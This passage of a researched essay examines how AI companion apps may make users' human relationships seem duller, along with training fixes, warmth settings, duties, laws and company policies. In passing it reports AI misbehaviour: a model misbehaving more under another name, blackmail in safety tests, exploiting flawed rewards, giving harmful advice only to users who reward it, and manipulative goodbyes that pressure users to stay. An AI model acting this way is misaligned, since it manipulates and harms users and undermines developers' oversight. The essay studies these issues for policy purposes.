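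But the researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They think the model then relied less on the character it had learned in safety training and more on how AI systems behave in fiction. Companion apps usually give a model a new name and personality, sometimes written by users, so a model trained to be a considerate assistant may be less considerate when it plays a character such as a jealous boyfriend.

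Other evidence on whether such training carries over is mixed. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models trained on identical examples could adopt different values, depending on which written principles they had learned about first. A companion trained on examples of encouraging users to ring a friend might therefore learn to care about friendships, or just to end conversations early.

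OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of training a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems tended to disappear after the model had learned to reason. They also didn't carry over to more realistic tests of conversations and tasks. Lindsey (2026), a member of Anthropic's interpretability team, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The success with blackmail may therefore not be typical even of Anthropic's own models.

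Results are better for problems that developers can already measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods for ten such problems, including sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't trained against, in longer conversations and on larger models. Less sycophancy might well make a companion safer. But the agents had benchmarks to aim for, and no benchmark has yet been shown to predict whether a companion will make users enjoy time with friends less.

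One advantage of written principles over a formula is that a model can apply them with judgement, treating a boyfriend who never listens differently from a friend who is tired on a Friday. That judgement can go wrong if the model has too little information about the user. Urging someone to spend more time with friends is little help if he has none, and a model that keeps doing it will seem preachy or controlling.

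Later training can also override a model's principles. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards. If a company taught a companion to care about users' friendships and then trained it on engagement, the second step might undo the first. Anthropic has used these methods in every Claude model it has released since Opus 4.5, but the published tests measure how the models behave, not how satisfied users are with the rest of their lives.

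### Choosing how warm the system should be

A company could also fix a companion's warmth at a level that training for engagement can't raise. Kirk and colleagues' steering vector works much like this.

This is the only one of these approaches that researchers have tested on people for a month with several randomly assigned settings. The results don't show which setting is best. Since moderate warmth produced the most attachment, making a very warm companion slightly cooler could make people more attached to it. Kirk and colleagues also didn't measure how much people enjoyed other people's company, so a level of warmth that limits attachment might still raise users' standards for others.

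To find out, a company could randomly assign users to five levels of warmth for several months and compare the average values of u and L in each group. The ordinary-life formula works well here because it needs only one score per level. It would also be much harder to game than in training, which adjusts billions of numbers and may produce a companion that gets users to report better weeks than they had. Here the company would only choose among five levels, none of which was trained to influence the survey. It would still need a group without a companion to estimate B.

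A companion trained to show less warmth could still make friends seem worse by comparison, because it can agree with everything a user says, reply at three in the morning and remember what she said last Tuesday. A single level of warmth also won't suit everyone. Someone who has just been bereaved may need more than someone who wants help with a difficult email.

Letting users set the level would solve that problem, but many would probably choose the most agreeable companion, as many participants did in Ibrahim and colleagues' last study. Users who dislike a cooler companion can also switch to a warmer one from another company. The people most drawn to warmth would probably be the first to leave, so the limit wouldn't protect them.

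## What designers owe their users and what rules now require

A company that makes its companion less warm may lose users to one that doesn't. A law that binds every company could remove that disadvantage, but it would need a justification that applies even to the woman in the dinner example, who likes her companion and hasn't been lied to about it.

### What the company might have done wrong

Perhaps a user never agreed to let a companion make the rest of her life feel worse, because she couldn't foresee it. People are bad at predicting how an extraordinary experience will affect their conversations afterwards, and she probably expected pleasant evenings with the companion and no change in her other evenings. If ignorance is the only problem, the company can solve it with a warning, though an honest one would be rather weak. In one trial, people who spent three weeks with an agreeable AI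 were slightly less satisfied with other people than those who used a neutral one, and nobody knows the effect of a year's use. Most people would carry on despite the warning, as they are entitled to. But users' ignorance does support a duty for companies to study the longer-term effects, since a company with millions of users can measure them far better than any single user could.

A warning helps less if the system adapts to each user, because knowing that it may find your weak points doesn't tell you what they are. A novel is the same for every reader, but a chatbot can learn what keeps a particular person up until two in the morning. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, a model learned to recognise the few users who would reward harmful advice and gave it only to them.

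But good friends adapt to a person too. They learn to call on the anniversary of her father's death. We would think badly of a friend who noticed that she hates to seem rude and used this to keep her on the phone, especially if he was paid by the minute. So the argument counts against goodbyes that pressure her to stay and flattery tailored to her, but not against a companion that learns she likes short answers, even if her friends then seem long-winded.

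The friend may also have a complaint, since she never agreed to any of this and has lost some of the woman's attention. But nobody owes a friend undiminished interest in her landlord. If the woman had taken up chess, the friend might have lost just as many evenings with her and would have had no complaint against the chess club. Children have a stronger claim because they depend on a parent's attention and can't find another parent. The friend's claim is also stronger if the companion calls her selfish after hearing one side of an argument, because it has then done more than take up the woman's time.

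Small withdrawals can also add up. Suppose four friends have dinner only when all four can come, and each can come nine times in ten. About 66% of their dinners happen. If companions make staying in more tempting and each friend now comes eight times in ten, only 41% happen. The group has lost more than a third of its dinners, even though each friend may be content with her own choices. This would be a good reason to regulate if companions do keep people at home, but Ibrahim and colleagues' trial found no significant change in the time people spent with others.

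### Dogs, novels and the widower

We don't object to love stories or travel, though both can raise people's standards. Someone who reads a lot of love stories may find her boyfriend dull, and the visitors to the Boston church who felt well travelled left early. If raising a standard were wrong in itself, it would be wrong to be a patient and funny friend, because other friends might seem worse by comparison.

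A patient friend and an AI companion differ in degree. The friend raises the woman's standards but also shows that a person can meet them. She isn't available at all hours, which leaves room for other people. These differences justify some care in designing companions, but I doubt they would justify a ban, and few people have proposed one for adults.

Adults are also free to prefer an artificial pleasure. A woman who would rather talk to an AI companion than to her friend may have found out what she likes. Many people live with a dog and see few visitors, and few would call this a reason to breed less devoted dogs. Her freedom is a weaker defence of the product if the company manipulated her into the preference, but it would be insulting to assume that everyone with this preference was manipulated.

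The widower's weeks are bad with or without a companion. If a company makes its companion less warm to protect the woman's dinners, he loses that warmth too, though he has no dinners to protect. That favours duties that don't make the companion worse for him, such as not letting it beg him to stay.

### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted while they floated in a tank, believing it was all really happening. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in because we want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just feel as if we do. If that is right, the woman could be happier with her companion and still have lost something she cares about, such as being known by someone with troubles of her own.

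In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the question. He asked students to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine, and to choose whether to return to real life. When the scenario gave no details of that life, nearly half chose to stay. People who cared mainly about reality should have left, so perhaps many of us prefer the life we already have. Someone who has had an AI companion for two years is in a similar position. Her wish to keep it and a non-user's distaste for it are both weak evidence of whether it is good for her.

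Nozick's example also leaves out most of what matters here. People in his tank come out only briefly every two years, and they need not worry about those they leave behind, who can plug in too. The woman's companion is a problem because she still goes out to dinner with a friend who has not plugged in. She also knows that she is talking to an AI, and what it tells her about a boyfriend who never listens may be true. Nozick therefore gives us a reason to care about more than how happy she says she is, but not a reason to take her companion away.

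### Duties that an outsider could check

In *Real Virtuality* (2016), Michael Madary and Thomas Metzinger proposed that researchers should not run a virtual reality (VR) experiment if they can foresee serious or lasting harm. They wanted consent forms to state that VR can have lasting effects on behaviour and that some of its risks may be unknown. For consumers, they called for long-term studies of immersion and worried about users who neglect other people and their physical surroundings.

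Mel Slater and colleagues (2020) also raised a concern about what they call superrealism, as headsets become more convincing. Parsons cites a related argument that if a simulation effectively recreates a real situation, researchers should protect participants as they would in the real one. Parsons recommends that clinicians who use VR get clear consent, monitor patients closely during sessions and leave them free to withdraw. Clinicians should also tell patients about the alternatives. In a trial of 162 soldiers with combat trauma, for example, talking therapy relieved symptoms better than VR three and six months later. A company that sells a companion as a cure for loneliness might likewise have to mention that texting a fellow student worked better in one experiment.

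For AI, the best-known proposal is socioaffective alignment, from *Why human–AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) by Hannah Rose Kirk, Iason Gabriel and colleagues. They argue that developers should consider the relationship that forms between a system and its user, not just single replies, because that relationship changes what the user wants. They describe three tensions: between present enjoyment and long-term well-being, between influencing people and respecting their autonomy, and between companionship from AI and people's need for each other. The dinner example mostly concerns the last. Naming these tensions doesn't settle how much weight each side deserves, so a company could endorse the whole paper without changing its product.

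More specific duties are easier to enforce.

| Duty | A check that an outsider could make |
|---|---|
| Easy exits | Count the steps needed to end a session, silence notifications and delete the account, and compare them with the steps needed to sign up |
| No pressure at goodbye | Say goodbye 200 times in different ways and count the replies that try to delay the user |
| Gradual return from immersion | Randomly give users a slow or a sudden exit and ask about their mood an hour later |
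| Honest limits on claimed feelings | Ask whether the companion misses or needs the user, including after weeks of role-play |
| Support for human ties | Describe a dull evening with a friend and see whether the companion runs the friend down |
| Notice before removal | Look for a guaranteed notice period, and test whether exported conversations open without the app |

If none of the 200 replies is manipulative, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 15,000 manipulative replies for every million goodbyes.

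Some of the duties also need exceptions. A user may want a jealous character in a story, and it would be reasonable to let the character claim feelings as long as the system answers truthfully when the user steps out of the story. Companions should support users' relationships with other people without nagging, particularly when a user has nobody to call. A companion could also pass every check in the table and still make the woman's friend seem dull by being good company. Designers would discover this only by measuring users' satisfaction with ordinary life, so the duty to find out may matter most.

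### Laws for adults and laws for children

The main laws differ a great deal in how far along they are and in who can enforce them.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | In force since November 2025 | Attorney general |
| California, SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Injured people can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
| California, SB 1119 | Signed in September 2026; most duties start in July 2027 | Public prosecutors, and children who suffer actual harm |
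| New York, Article 48 | Signed in October 2026; starts on 1 January 2027 | Attorney general, up to $25,000 per violation |
| China, Interim Measures | In force since 15 July 2026 | Government regulators |
| EU, AI Act | Ban on harmful manipulation since February 2025; chatbot disclosure since August 2026 | Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices |

American laws do little for adults beyond requiring disclosure and protection from self-harm. California's SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) covers AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Operators must tell users that a chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person might think it was. They must also have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and referring users to crisis services.

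New York's Article 47 requires a similar protocol. Under the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), users must also be told that they are not talking to a human. This notice is required at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours after that. Participants in Fang and colleagues' trial used their chatbot for about five minutes a day, so hardly any would have seen the three-hour reminder.

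California came close to regulating how AI companions keep adults engaged. An earlier version of SB 243, which a State Assembly committee analysed, would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companions from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals as slot machines do. The final law doesn't include this requirement.

Children get much more protection under California's SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. The law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025, and even OpenAI supported it (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The default settings in the text on GovBuddy (*SB 1119*, 2026) limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day, and turn off push notifications. Only a parent can change the time limits. Operators must take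 reasonable measures to stop a companion from claiming to have emotions, expressing romantic interest, flattering a child excessively, discouraging breaks or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support.

SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's duties towards users known to be minors, such as reminding them every three hours to take a break. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, but the replacement duties don't start until July 2027, so neither set seems to apply for the first six months of that year.

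New York's Article 48 goes further. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists twelve kinds of feature that operators may offer only to users they have confirmed to be adults. These include implying a personal relationship, giving personal opinions, flattery, and asking unprompted about the user's emotions. With minors, a chatbot also may not use personal matters that the user mentioned in an earlier session.

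The memory rule could backfire because it covers information about a user's mental health and has no stated exception for safety. A chatbot might have to ignore that a user mentioned self-harm the day before. California's limits on memory, by contrast, exempt information needed to keep a child safe.

Critics also find New York's law too broad. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* quotes a business group's warning that the bill would effectively shut minors out of increasingly essential tools. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum says several categories are vague, which makes it hard to tell where ordinary responsiveness ends. For example, a chatbot that tells a pupil which essay draft it prefers may be giving a personal opinion.

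Because the law requires operators to treat anyone of unknown age as a possible minor, an adult who wants a less emotionally warm companion could get one by refusing the age check, unless the company denies her access.

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's maker, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they check for harm to children. It used its power to conduct studies, which doesn't require it to suspect anyone of breaking the law. In October 2025, senators introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. A year later, Levy described Congress as doing little to regulate AI. States have been more aggressive, and eight of them sued OpenAI in October 2026, claiming that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.

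### How close the rules come to comparison

None of these laws mentions the possibility that a companion makes other people seem worse, but several restrict companion behavior that could contribute to it. California will bar companions from claiming that a special relationship lets them understand a child. New York's limits on flattery, memory and simulated friendship would remove much of what the woman's friend can't match. Both sets of rules are for minors, so they wouldn't cover the woman, who is an adult.

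Time limits probably wouldn't help much. A teenager could still spend 14 hours a week with a companion under California's default limits, while Ibrahim and colleagues found lower satisfaction after only 12 conversations in three weeks.

Optimising chatbots for engagement remains largely legal. New York bars it only when it overrides a chatbot's safety guardrails, so a company can still train its chatbot to prolong conversations as long as the guardrails work.

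The EU's AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, including harm to someone else. In principle, this could cover harm to a friend whom the user neglects. But a slightly duller dinner together is unlikely to be significant harm, and an AI companion isn't manipulative merely because it is patient. California's definition of emotional harm to a child similarly requires the harm to be severe.

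In November 2025, the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for using AI companions without parental consent. The European Commission has also been planning a Digital Fairness Act to tackle manipulative and addictive design.

China's Interim Measures come closest to addressing this problem. They apply to services that simulate human personality to provide continuous emotional interaction (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*). Article 8 prohibits providers from excessively accommodating users, and from inducing emotional dependence or addiction that damages their real relationships (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *When AI Companions Disappear*). Unlike the American limits on flattery, this protects adults. Providers must also issue reminders when users seem to rely on the service too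 much, and after every two hours of continuous use (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

Even Article 8 is mainly about dependence. Someone can find her friends dull without depending on her companion, and a regulator would struggle to show that the companion caused this. The article's ban on excessive accommodation may be more useful, because inspectors could test for it without examining anyone's friendships.

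### What the companies promise

OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI have each made commitments about engagement or reliance. In August 2025, OpenAI said it doesn't judge ChatGPT by how much time people spend on it, and added reminders to take a break during long sessions. That October, it updated its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, with a section on respecting real-world ties. The section discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant, even if they think of ChatGPT as a companion.

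In the January 2026 version of its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. We return to such friends because they add something to our lives, not because we feel compelled to. Anthropic accepts emotional reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, and asks Claude to care whether people have other sources of support.

This is a good standard for ruling out clinginess, but it does little to stop users from comparing people unfavourably with their companion. A companion that matches a trusted friend and never gets tired makes a tired friend look bad. Asking whether users would approve on reflection may not help either. The young man who called Grok the perfect model had reflected on it, and he thought comparing people with Grok had improved his judgement.

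Character.AI has relied more on restricting children's access, and in November 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. It also tells users that the characters aren't real and notifies them after an hour-long session. Adults can still have open-ended chats, and in De Freitas and colleagues' 2025 audit, 26.5% of Character.AI's replies to a goodbye were manipulative.

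Of the three companies, OpenAI has published the most figures on reliance, covering both how its models reply and how many users show signs of attachment. But none of the three appears to have published evidence on whether its product makes users enjoy time with other people less.

### What the change in China cost users

The Interim Measures prohibit virtual partners and relatives for minors but not for adults. Even so, several large Chinese services withdrew companions from adults too. Yuan and colleagues cite press reports from 4 July 2026 that Doubao and Qianwen would retire their user-created characters on 15 July, the day the Measures took effect. The government had published the Measures in April, so the companies had three months to prepare, but users who learned of the closure from those reports had 11 days.

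Yuan and colleagues studied how people reacted on RedNote, a Chinese social media platform, by analysing 89 posts made between April and August and more than 3,400 comments and replies. Some people kept their old accounts in case the companion came back. Others copied its personality and their past conversations to another app, with mixed results. One could still talk naturally and found that details of earlier conversations had survived, while another felt they had lost their lover a second time.

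How much people could save depended partly on the company. One user reported that Doubao offered no way to export conversations, while another described exporting and backing up conversations from Qianwen. How much people could save also depended on money and skill. When someone suggested rebuilding a companion on a home computer, one person replied that they didn't have a computer. Volunteers shared tools and instructions, and some helped strangers sort and save their conversations.

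People disagreed about who was to blame. Some thought the rules had left companies little choice. Others suspected the companies of dropping a free service to push users towards a paid one, and pointed out that some rival companions were still running. Yuan and colleagues don't take a side, and their data can't show why any company acted as it did.

Like the studies of Reddit posts, this one can't show how common the distress was. The sample is thinnest for the period after the shutdown, because 14 of the 34 posts selected from that period had disappeared before the researchers could collect the discussions. The remaining posts may give a poor picture of how people adapted.

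Still, some of the harm looks avoidable. The Measures require companies to give notice of a closure and to let users copy their data, but don't set a minimum notice period or require a format that another app could read. A regulator could add both without weakening protection for minors. Yuan and colleagues also suggest that companies should state which changes the law requires and which are their own decision, and should let people read old conversations after a companion stops replying. Many users seemed willing to compromise. One would have accepted identity checks or reasonable charges if existing relationships could continue.

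The shutdown was also a rare chance to test whether AI companions make ordinary life feel worse by comparison, because many people lost their companions on the same day for a reason unrelated to how their own friendships were going. Nobody seems to have asked these users whether they enjoyed time with friends more afterward.
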